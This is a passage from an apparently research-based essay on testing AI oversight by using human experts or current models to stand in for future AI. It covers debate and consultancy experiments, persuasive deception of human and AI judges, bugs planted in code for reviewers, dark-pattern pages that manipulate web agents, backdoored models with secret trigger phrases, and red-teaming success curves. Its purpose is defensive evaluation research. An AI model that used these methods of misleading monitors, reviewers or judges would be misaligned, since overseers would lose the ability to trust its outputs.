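Michael and colleagues predicted that greater skill would make debate work better and consultancy work worse. Their results fit this prediction. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. But skill wasn't the only difference between GPT-4 and the human debaters, because GPT-4's developers had trained it to be honest and helpful, which probably made it worse at lying.

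The other support comes from an analysis of the judges' mistakes. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. A more skilled debater would do this less often. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better. Each condition produced only about 25 mistakes, so these percentages correspond to about 11 debates and 13 consultancies.

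The argument about consultancy is simpler because nobody opposes a dishonest consultant. In a debate, greater skill helps both sides, so the prediction holds only if it helps the honest side more. The researchers acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a strong dishonest strategy. Irving and Askell had already raised this problem, noting that an experiment tests honesty only against the lies that people tried, and that an AI trained to win might find others.

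### Checking the prediction with AI debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions from the same collection of stories and again hid the stories from the judge, but the debaters were AIs. To make the debaters more persuasive, they used best-of-n sampling with up to 16 versions of each argument. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while an AI judge was right in 76% and 54%.

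The researchers then compared debaters of different strength in a tournament and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. As predicted, the AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. The debaters' advantage from having the correct answer also grew with their rating, so in these debates skill did help the honest side more. Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants already argued well for correct answers, so selection mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones. This comparison across many levels of skill used only AI judges, since human judges saw only the most persuasive debaters.

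In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a weaker version of the pattern across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. All the judges were AI models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, and stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. But the advantage of arguing for the correct answer did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and choosing the best of four arguments made little difference.

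They also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped most judges when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. When the debaters were more capable than the judge but had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. This is discouraging for anyone using these experiments to stand in for future AI, whose advantage will often lie in reasoning rather than in having read a particular document.

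*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, before human and AI judges. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and no text was hidden from the judges. The researchers arranged for about half the judges in the groups to begin with a false general belief about the topic. They asked for answers before and after the debate to measure whether it changed people's minds in the right direction.

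Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but showed no real change after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The study split 507 participants across five conditions, so each figure is based on roughly a hundred people. With groups of that size, the gap between the two final accuracies could be due to chance, and the improvement within the debate group is better evidence. Debate corrected more false beliefs than it created, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

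Most of the AI judges did not benefit from debate. When they were not instructed to hold a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. These judges often started with high accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data, so a debate could add little to what they knew and could easily confuse them. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief, two of the five commercial models improved significantly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50% to 60%.

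### Why the results do not line up neatly

The four studies ask similar questions with different materials, and the differences matter more than the headline accuracies suggest.

| Study | Expert side | Judges | What gives the experts their advantage | Accuracy, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people; GPT-4 | People | A story the judge cannot read | 84% against 74% with people; 78% against 80% with GPT-4 |
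| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 arguments | People; AI models | A story the judge cannot read | 88% against 78% for people; 76% against 54% for an AI judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini Pro 1.5, best of 4 arguments in debate | AI models | A hidden article in three tasks; greater ability in the rest | Debate higher on every task |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People; AI models | Greater ability and knowledge | 58% against 49% for people; 79% against 77% for Claude Sonnet 4 |

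The two experiments differed in their judges and in the evidence available to them, so the fall from 88% to 58% among human judges should not be attributed to a more capable debater. In Khan's story debates, judges started with no opinion and could rely on genuine quotations. Many of Carro's judges started with a false belief, and they had no such verified evidence. Khan's judges were also trained and selected, whereas Carro's were online recruits who each saw one debate.

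Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy in both studies, but much less so in Carro's. In Khan's debates without judge questions, judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. In Carro's study, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An organization that accepted only confident judgments would therefore need to measure the error rate again for each new kind of question.

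Carro's study also used debaters of only one skill level, so it cannot show whether greater skill helps or hurts. A clean test of the prediction would have the same human judges assess human experts and a range of AI debaters, with the same questions and access to evidence. None of the four studies did this, and none used reinforcement learning to train its debaters to win. Such training might uncover dishonest strategies that prompting does not.

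The evidence is stronger for the part about consultancy. The part about debate is well supported when debaters can quote from a text that the judge cannot read, but it remains uncertain when their only advantage is better reasoning.

### Whether human experts still mark an upper limit

Using experts to stand in for future AI makes sense only while the experts outperform available models on the task being tested. In 2023, skilled people deceived judges three times as often as GPT-4 did. In a later experiment with a newer model and different people, the model did better than the people.

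In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to promote the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. The quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

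| Answer the persuader promoted | Quiz takers who chose it: human persuader | Quiz takers who chose it: Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 67.5% |

Claude's advantage was about three points when it promoted the truth and ten when it promoted a falsehood. The advantage had less room to grow in the first case because most people already chose the right answer.

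This set-up is close to consultancy, because a single persuader argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody replies, so it offers another check on the 2023 prediction. Each question had two possible answers, so accuracy can be calculated from how often quiz takers chose the wrong one. They were right about 75% of the time with human persuaders and about 71% with Claude. The more persuasive consultant, Claude, did leave people less accurate overall.

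*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found AI more persuasive than people. Both were more persuasive when arguing for true claims, but the difference was smaller for the AI. The paper suggests it could shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. Participants who were confident of the truth were somewhat harder to convince of falsehoods, but 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong to begin with.

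A review of earlier experiments appears to contradict these results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations (g = 0.02), which would be less than half a percentage point on Liu's quiz. Liu and colleagues found a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations.

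The two results are compatible because the average covers very different experiments, including an earlier version of Liu's study. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not respond to objections. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most measured attitudes, such as those towards a policy or a vaccine, which may be harder to change than an answer to a quiz question. The review found that results varied far more than chance would explain. Model, form of conversation and subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, although none of them was statistically significant alone. Twelve comparisons are too few to separate their effects well. For example, every comparison with a GPT-3 model used single messages, and every comparison with a Claude model used conversation.

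An average over old and new models is therefore a poor guide to whether people can still stand in for the strongest persuader. The review's search ended in May 2025, and its newest models were several generations ahead of its oldest. Liu's result is more relevant to conversation with a recent model, but it doesn't settle the question for experts either. Liu's persuaders were ordinary online recruits with a financial incentive, who may have been much less skilled than competitive debaters. Claude's advantage also faded during the quiz as people discovered that its advice was unreliable, whereas the human persuaders did not become less persuasive.

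Evaluators can no longer assume that a human persuader is a harder test than a current model. They can check by giving their experts and their strongest model the same task and the same target. If the model misleads the target more often, the experts' results don't show how well the most capable existing writer can mislead it, let alone a future one.

### Errors that experts put into code

Experts can also imitate a future AI's mistakes by hiding faults in otherwise good work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to insert subtle errors into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had found it during a review. The evaluators therefore know what a reviewer ought to find, as they do with a planted message.

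The researchers used such examples to train a model that writes code reviews, then tested it on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. Evaluators preferred its reviews to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. Training on inserted errors had therefore taught the model something useful for natural ones. However, the researchers caution that the two kinds of error are distributed quite differently. A reviewer that catches a high share of inserted errors may not catch the same share of natural ones.

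Tests that rely on inserted errors also leave out errors that people would not think of, much as the code review benchmark left out problems that no human reviewer had raised.

Kenton and colleagues found a related problem with arguments. Judges were worse at noticing a consultant's wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when it had been assigned. Wrong answers were assigned regardless of how hard the question was, but consultants that chose their own answers were wrong mostly on harder questions, and the researchers think this explains the difference. A test with assigned errors can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it will be when the AI is sincerely mistaken. Evaluators can reduce this bias by placing errors where current models tend to go wrong, instead of spreading them evenly.

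### What people imitate well and what they imitate badly

Human experts are especially useful for imitating an AI's intent to mislead. A debater can decide to mislead a particular judge, notice which argument is working and withhold the quotation that would reveal the answer. Models trained to be honest may make only a weak attempt at this, as GPT-4 seems to have done. Experts also know their field, including which mistakes look harmless to outsiders. A security engineer knows which missing check an attacker would exploit, and can write a reassuring comment that a busy colleague would believe.

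Human experts cannot produce as much content as an AI can. Michael and colleagues collected 250 sessions with human experts over about six months, while Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to AI models. If a dishonest trick turned up in one session in 1,000, there would be only a 22% chance of seeing it at all in 250 sessions. Human-written tests are therefore good for finding weaknesses that a clever person would look for, but not for finding rare ones by search.

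Human experts are slower than AI, which affects the design of the experiment as well as its size. Researchers have to hide how long a human liar takes, and they cannot test what happens when a writer invents a consistent story instantly or tries hundreds of replies before sending one. People also stay at about the same level of skill while AI improves, so the same experts become a weaker stand-in for future AI each year.

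The most serious gap is the lack of *unfamiliar forms*. The human debaters wrote short passages of ordinary English, and the contractors inserted the kinds of errors programmers recognize. Asking them to write more strangely would add only the kinds of strangeness they could think of.

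## Experiments with content written by current models, strengthened or made strange

Human experts write too slowly to turn up rare failures, and they write in forms that other people recognize. Evaluators can instead have current models write the test material, since models write faster and may also write some of it in less recognizable forms. The simplest version uses the strongest available model as the generator and a weaker model as the target. For example, a company that wants to know how well its monitor will handle code from next year's agents can test a two-year-old monitor on code written by this year's best agent.

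This recreates the capability gap at a lower level of ability, so it is a good guide to the future only if the size of the gap matters more than the level. An old monitor might miss a fault because it loses track of a long file. Next year's monitor may handle long files but miss a fault because it cannot follow the stronger agent's proof that the code is safe. The gap could be equally wide in both cases, but testing for the first weakness would not show whether a monitor has the second.

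### Ways to strengthen the generator

Evaluators can make the generator write more like a future model by giving it more computation. A model that reasons for an hour before it writes will make fewer mistakes and foresee more objections, as a more capable model might without the extra time. But it will still be unable to produce some ideas, however long it reasons.

Extra reasoning can also change the text in ways unrelated to its quality. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to change other models' answers to factual and opinion questions. Adding the writer's reasoning raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 percentage points. But meaningless padding, or a conclusion repeated several times, could persuade as well as coherent reasoning or better. Evaluators who give a generator more time should therefore hold the length of its final text constant,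 or they may only measure how easily long messages persuade the target.

Picking the best of many drafts imitates a future writer's reliability. If a model finds a correct proof in 2% of its attempts, 200 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one, and a future model might succeed on its first attempt. But if the model finds the proof only once in a million attempts, 200 attempts have a 0.02% chance. The method also needs a reliable way to identify the best draft, and arguments have no equivalent of software tests.

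A generator can also be given information that the target lacks, which imitates greater knowledge but not the ability to discover it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had AI advocates argue 15 real appeal cases before AI judges. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no agreed right answer. In one experiment, two copies of the same model argued against each other, and only one had seen a summary of the lawyers' original arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but most of these differences could individually be due to chance. The summary helped GPT-4o more than the stronger GPT-5.1. Extra information may therefore help the strongest generators least, although these are the ones evaluators would most like to strengthen.

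Adding text doesn't always make a test harder. In the same study, the advocate that made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time with the Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro as judge. Adding text imitates the scale at which a future AI could write, but it leaves out coordination, such as a hundred harmless-looking code changes that together open a security hole.

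Evaluators can imitate an AI that works alongside the target for weeks by exposing the target to text for longer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs, and their behavior when using tools, shifted as material built up in a conversation, whether through debate, persuasion or ordinary reading. The shifts from reading were small but grew with the length and coherence of the text. If evaluators write all the text in advance, however, the test doesn't cover an AI that learns about the target as they interact.

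### Persuasion on an unrelated subject

Persuasive text about one subject could also change how an agent later works on another. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect, which they call *persuasion propagation*. The agent first gave its view on a controversial topic such as climate geoengineering. A second model then argued for the opposite view, and the agent had to respond and restate that view in its own words. The agent then did an unrelated coding or web research task. The researchers compared this with a neutral conversation of the same number of turns, and with no earlier conversation.

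| Average result | No earlier conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time on coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Web research took 56% longer after persuasion than after the neutral conversation, but only 15% longer than with no conversation, and the number of websites hardly differed between persuasion and no conversation. The neutral conversation was the outlier in coding too. The effect was about the same whether or not the agent had changed its mind, and it was no larger in agents that were easier to persuade.

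The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier conversation changes later work, but weak evidence that persuasion causes the change. In a separate test, the researchers told agents just before a web task that they either held or rejected the view. Agents told they held it ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for the others. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, so stronger agents may respond differently.

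### Manipulative web pages

*Dark patterns* are designs that steer people into choices they did not mean to make, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive shipping. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested whether they also work on AI agents that use websites. Gemini 2.5 models built shopping, booking and search tasks around published descriptions of dark patterns. An agent attempted each task, and its results guided changes to make the pattern more effective. The researchers allowed only one round of changes so that the designs would not become too specialized against that agent. People then checked the tasks and discarded almost 70%, leaving 600. The researchers added 100 dark patterns from real websites.

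Six agents fell for the generated patterns in 60% to 79% of runs, while 200 human participants did so 31% of the time. The patterns clearly caused the agents' failures, since without them every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks and none reached the unwanted outcome.

The real websites provide a check on the generated ones. The agents fell for real patterns in 55% to 71% of runs, on average about five percentage points less often than for generated ones. The most and least susceptible agents were the same in both sets. The other four changed places, but their rates on the real websites were too close for their order there to mean much. The generated pages were therefore a fairly good stand-in for pages designed by people.

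It is unclear whether the generated patterns can also stand in for pages designed by a more capable AI. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 76% of the patterns, although the same model had written them, so fooling the agents did not require a more capable designer. Such a designer might find tricks that appear in none of the published descriptions.

### Whether stronger readers resist better

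Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. Among Qwen 2.5-VL models, the share of runs in which the pattern worked rose from 38.5% for the smallest (3 billion parameters) to 73.7% for the largest (72 billion). The share of completed tasks also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. In at least about half of the smallest model's runs, then, the task was not completed and the pattern did not work. Many of those runs probably failed before the pattern could have any effect. A fairer comparison would count only the runs in which the agent reached the manipulative element.

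Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar rise, from 37.6% to 71.2%, when it could reason for longer, perhaps again partly because it got further. But its reasoning also contains a more direct sign of influence. A pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it was "gone forever". With little room to reason, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another model. With more room, it closed the pop-up, later recalled it as a possible sign of quality, and bought the advertised air fryer. OpenAI's o3 showed no such trend, and GPT-5 fell for somewhat fewer patterns than the older GPT-4o (71% against 79%).

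In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. They added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of mathematics problems and asked 14 AI judges to score the solutions from 0 to 5. One technique was to claim that the solution used reasoning the judge had approved before. A single technique raised a judge's average score on a set of problems by up to 8%, and a combination of two by up to 11%. Llama 3.1 70B gave inflated scores more often than the 8B version. Asking a judge to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the judge included the persuasive claims in its reasoning.

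The researchers measured the strength of the effect only where scores rose, which hides a difference between the judges. Across 42 combinations of technique and problem set, GPT-3.5's scores rose in 34, while GPT-4o's rose in 14 and fell in 28. A claim that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six problem sets. Some of these sentences seem to have led the stronger model to score the solution lower. The sentences came from fixed templates and were not adapted to a particular judge.

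The legal study best explains why the answers differ. Suttle and Lillis measured susceptibility in two ways. In the two-sided test, a judge read arguments by two different AI advocates, and they recorded how often the more persuasive advocate won, whichever side it was on. In the one-sided test, the judge first decided the case from the facts alone, then received only an argument for the opposite result. They also reversed the order of the two sides to see whether that changed the decision.

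| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Decision changes after a one-sided argument | Decision changes when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 93% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 58% |

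GPT-5 nano looks like the most resistant judge in the two-sided test and one of the least resistant in the one-sided test. It changed 58% of its decisions when only the order of the arguments changed, so it probably could not tell which argument was better. The weakest advocate beat the strongest 37% of the time, probably because the judge was often guessing. A low susceptibility score can therefore mean either that a reader has its own well-founded view or that it doesn't understand what it is reading.

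The form of the conversation also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of one-sided trials when it saw only the facts and the argument, and in 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier decision, followed by a user arguing against that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to models' tendency to agree with users.

Current evidence suggests that stronger readers are usually better at resisting a one-sided argument when they can work out the answer themselves. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models were up to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The advantage is much less certain when an agent has to act on a page it has little reason to distrust. All these experiments also gave weak and strong readers the same material, whereas a future reader will face a writer that has improved too.

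Evaluators cannot rely on experts to identify which arguments would make the hardest test for an AI. Two law graduates compared pairs of the advocates' arguments and agreed on only 100 of 180. Neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although it was consistently the least persuasive to the AI judges.

### Strange scenarios and invented conventions

None of this material differs in kind from what people write. One way to produce less familiar material is to generate scenarios by combining ingredients from a list. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes this for decisions that rarely arise in ordinary use. In one example, an AI encounters a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions. A program can vary the argument, the setting, the length of the conversation and the user's apparent motive. With ten options for each, it can produce 10,000 scenarios.

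The essay distinguishes relevant from irrelevant variation with the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. Lighting and surface patterns don't affect whether something is a fork, so the network should learn to ignore them. The number of tines is relevant, and a network that has seen only forks with three to five tines may misclassify one with two. In the 10,000 scenarios, the setting and length are irrelevant, like the lighting, and the content of the argument is relevant, like the number of tines. A large test set can therefore vary widely in irrelevant ways and still contain only ten arguments, all of which people had already thought of.

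Evaluators can also make content strange by inventing the conventions and world view behind it. They might write a handbook for an imaginary profession in which reviewers must never criticize a colleague's work in writing. A model could then produce code changes, comments and disputes that take the handbook for granted. Before testing a reviewing model on this material, evaluators should ask it questions about the handbook to check that it understands the rules. If it understands them and stops reporting security holes, an unfamiliar but coherent outlook has changed its behavior. If it can't answer the questions, its failure to report the holes shows only that it was confused.

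Text written from an invented world view imitates a writer whose assumptions differ from the reader's. But the invented view is false, and it usually rearranges familiar ideas. A future AI might hold an unfamiliar view because it has discovered something true, and the right response could then be to accept part of it.

### Perturbing internal states

Some content is impossible to write today, even as an imitation. Evaluators can instead try to create the effect it might have inside the target. A neural network turns its input into *activations*, long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Latent adversarial training* changes these numbers directly, searching for a change that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well in spite of it. In Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*,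 the objective is:

min_θ Σ_i max_δᵢ L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the first part of the network, which turns input x_i into activations, and g is the rest, which turns activations into an answer. The loss L measures how far that answer is from the desired answer y_i. The inner step finds the perturbation δ_i, no larger than ε, that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss under that perturbation.

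The search can reach internal states that no real input would produce, which makes the method similar to using pseudo-inputs. A perturbation might put a model in the state that the true factors of RSA-2048 would cause, but the search provides no way to confirm that it has found that state. Failures in states that no text could cause would have zero weight in an estimate of the future failure rate.

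Casper and colleagues tested their models on attacks and hidden triggers that had played no part in training. They scored an image classifier on a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. Latent adversarial training improved this score by 68% more than training on perturbed images did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. For a language model with implanted triggers, latent training removed the triggers better on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings entrenched the triggers further.

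A later version aims the search at a specific kind of harm. In Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the inner step looks for the perturbation that makes a chosen harmful answer ỹ_i most likely:

min_δᵢ L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i)

They applied this to five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a request contained a secret phrase, and they did not use the phrase in training. For one model, the average safety score with the phrase present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with perturbations. The method also made Llama 3 8B harder to manipulate. An attack that writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue worked 49% of the time at first, 14% after ordinary safety training and 7% after training with perturbations.

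The results depended strongly on the choice of layer and the size of the perturbation, and all the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) later confirmed the weakness that the method addresses, finding that small shifts in activations could still make safety-trained models give unsafe responses. It also found that training with perturbations at individual layers helped. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) made the training more efficient, but tested it only on models that classify text, not on models that generate it.

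### Tolerance of noise or response to intelligence

A target could handle imaginary handbooks, random names and disturbed activations and still be persuaded by one well-chosen argument. Strange content may therefore test how well a model tolerates noise but reveal little about how it responds to an intelligent writer. Sheshadri and colleagues found an example. Their hardened version of Llama 3 had withstood most automated attacks, but it complied when a user wrote nothing strange and simply mentioned a school history lesson, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asked how to make one.

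The objection is weaker against latent perturbation, because Casper and colleagues compared their method with random perturbations of the same size. Training against the worst perturbation usually gave better results, so the search for it found something that random noise did not. But the search calculates which numbers to change and does not have to find words that lead a reader to a false conclusion, as an intelligent writer would.

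Defenders of strange content can reply that it is meant to widen coverage, and some evidence suggests that variety does this. *Broadening the training set for alignment* points to a 2016 experiment in which widely varying the colors, textures and furniture in a simulation helped a flying robot cope with real rooms. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors and had an AI investigator try to uncover them. The most effective tools used other models to generate diverse prompts. In both studies, however, nobody had chosen the variety to defeat the target. Real rooms are not designed to confuse robots, but a capable writer can search many unfamiliar forms for one that works on the reader. Strange content is therefore better preparation for accidental novelty than for novelty aimed at the reader.

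Evaluators can separate the two explanations for a failure by preparing three versions of the same strange text: a coherent case for a wrong conclusion, the same sentences in random order, and an equally coherent case for the right conclusion. If the target goes wrong on all three, the strangeness is confusing it. If it goes wrong only on the first, it is responding to the argument. If the first two mislead it equally often, as Zhao and colleagues' results with padding suggest could happen, the test has measured something other than the quality of the reasoning.

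## Measured trends across weaker and stronger generators

Giving a generator extra time or an unusual notation produces a single harder test, but evaluators can't tell how closely that test resembles what a future AI would write. A *graded series* uses several generators of increasing capability, so evaluators can at least measure a trend across them and extrapolate it past the strongest available.

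Khan and colleagues' tournament compared AI debaters across a range of strengths. Cuvin and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models on manipulative web pages had larger models read the same pages, so it did not measure the effect of a stronger generator.

### How to build a graded series

Suppose a company wants to know how well its code reviewer will handle code from next year's coding models. It ranks five existing coding models by some measure of capability, gives each the same 400 programming tasks, and has the same reviewer check every change under the same instructions. If the reviewer or the tasks differed between models, that difference could cause a trend in the reviewer's performance.

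The number of faults that get through depends on how often the generator makes a fault and how often the reviewer misses one. A stronger generator will probably make faults that are fewer but harder to see. These two trends could cancel out in the total, so the company should measure both rates and fit them separately.

For a rate r, such as the share of faulty changes that the reviewer approves, a common choice is a logistic curve, which is a straight line in the log odds:

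ln(r / (1 − r)) = a + b · c

Here c is the generator's capability, and the company estimates a and b from the data. Every prediction then falls between 0 and 100%. To forecast, the company reads the curve at the capability it expects next year.

Before relying on the curve, the company should fit it without the strongest models and check how well it predicts them. Holding back the strongest models tests whether the curve can predict beyond the end of the series, which is what the company needs. A model from the middle is much easier to predict because it has neighbors on both sides. *Retrospective* tests order the models by release date instead and hold back the newest. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) held back existing models in this way to test its predictions of benchmark scores, and also registered its curves in advance so that later models could test them. It found that some abilities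 that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which could be predicted from small models.

Even if the curve has the right shape, its uncertainty grows with distance. For a straight line through n generators, the standard error at capability c is

s · √(1/n + (c − c̄)² / Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

where c̄ is the average capability and s is the typical scatter of the generators around the line. With five generators at levels 1 to 5, the standard error is 0.45s in the middle of the series, 1.34s at level 7 and 2.26s at level 10. Running more tasks helps only with the part of s that comes from chance. Generators of equal capability also differ from one another, and it takes more generators to average that out.

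### Model size and political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade people. The 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, rated their agreement with political statements on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of the models. The model tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

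They ordered the models by scale, which they measured as *effective pre-training compute*, an estimate of the computation used in the first and largest stage of training. Later stages, together called *post-training*, teach a model to hold conversations, follow instructions and reason. The researchers gave some open models identical post-training, while the commercial models had their developers' own.

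| Models in the fit | Extra persuasion per tenfold increase in scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The open models give the clearest evidence that scale itself matters, because their training was meant to differ only in scale. However, future commercial models will resemble those in the last row, where the researchers found no reliable trend.

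On the line fitted to all the models, a model with ten times the compute of the 2025 frontier would be 1.59 points more persuasive, and one with a hundred times the compute would be 3.19 points more persuasive. But in a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. A gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute on the fitted line. A forecaster in August 2024 who knew the exact slope, and knew that the next GPT-4o would be no larger, would have predicted no change. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger.

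Post-training aimed at persuasion could also make up for a large difference in scale. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. The model then matched or beat the August version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times its estimated compute. The same method added only 0.63 points on average to models that their developers had already post-trained.

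Forecasters can't add a fixed amount for better post-training, because the gain depends on the method as well as the model. For the open models, using the reward model to choose replies added 2.32 points on average, while training them to copy successful conversations made no significant difference.

A forecast based on size therefore applies only if post-training stays as it is. The interval around the slope covers uncertainty about the effect of scale, but not about what developers might do next. Evaluators can partly allow for this by testing every generator with the best prompts and training they can find. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

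The study also found that the number of checkable factual claims a model made predicted its persuasiveness better than its size did. This number explained 75% of the variation in effects among the commercial models. When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. The March GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's. Yet telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a side effect of making so many.

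### Attack success and the capability gap

Hackenburg's readers were people, whose abilities change little from year to year. When the reader is a model, evaluators may want to know how much the result depends on the writer's capability relative to the reader's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) studied this in more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models for *red-teaming*, in which one party tries to make a model break its safety rules. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

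From these results they derived a curve that predicts the success rate against a fixed target from the capability gap.

An example with invented figures shows how evaluators could use such a curve. Suppose they measure capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. If the attacker's accuracy is A and the target's is T, one way to express the capability gap is the difference between their log odds of answering a question correctly:

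g = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T))

Suppose also that the success rate is a logistic function of this gap, with a slope of 2 and an intercept of −1:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(2g − 1))

Two equally capable models have a gap of 0, and the formula gives the attacker a 27% success rate. To reach 50%, the attacker needs a gap of 0.5, meaning its odds of answering an exam question correctly are about 1.6 times the target's.

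Evaluators could use this curve to forecast what happens to human testers as models improve. Take a person who scores 0.90 on MMLU-Pro.

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success of the human tester |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 27% |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | 8% |
| 0.99 | −2.40 | 0.3% |

A company that tested the strongest of these targets using only human attackers would expect about three successes in 1,000 attempts, whereas an attacker as capable as the target would succeed about 270 times on average. The low human rate would reflect the testers' disadvantage, so it would be poor evidence that the target could withstand another model. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers whose ability stays fixed, such as people, may become ineffective against future models.

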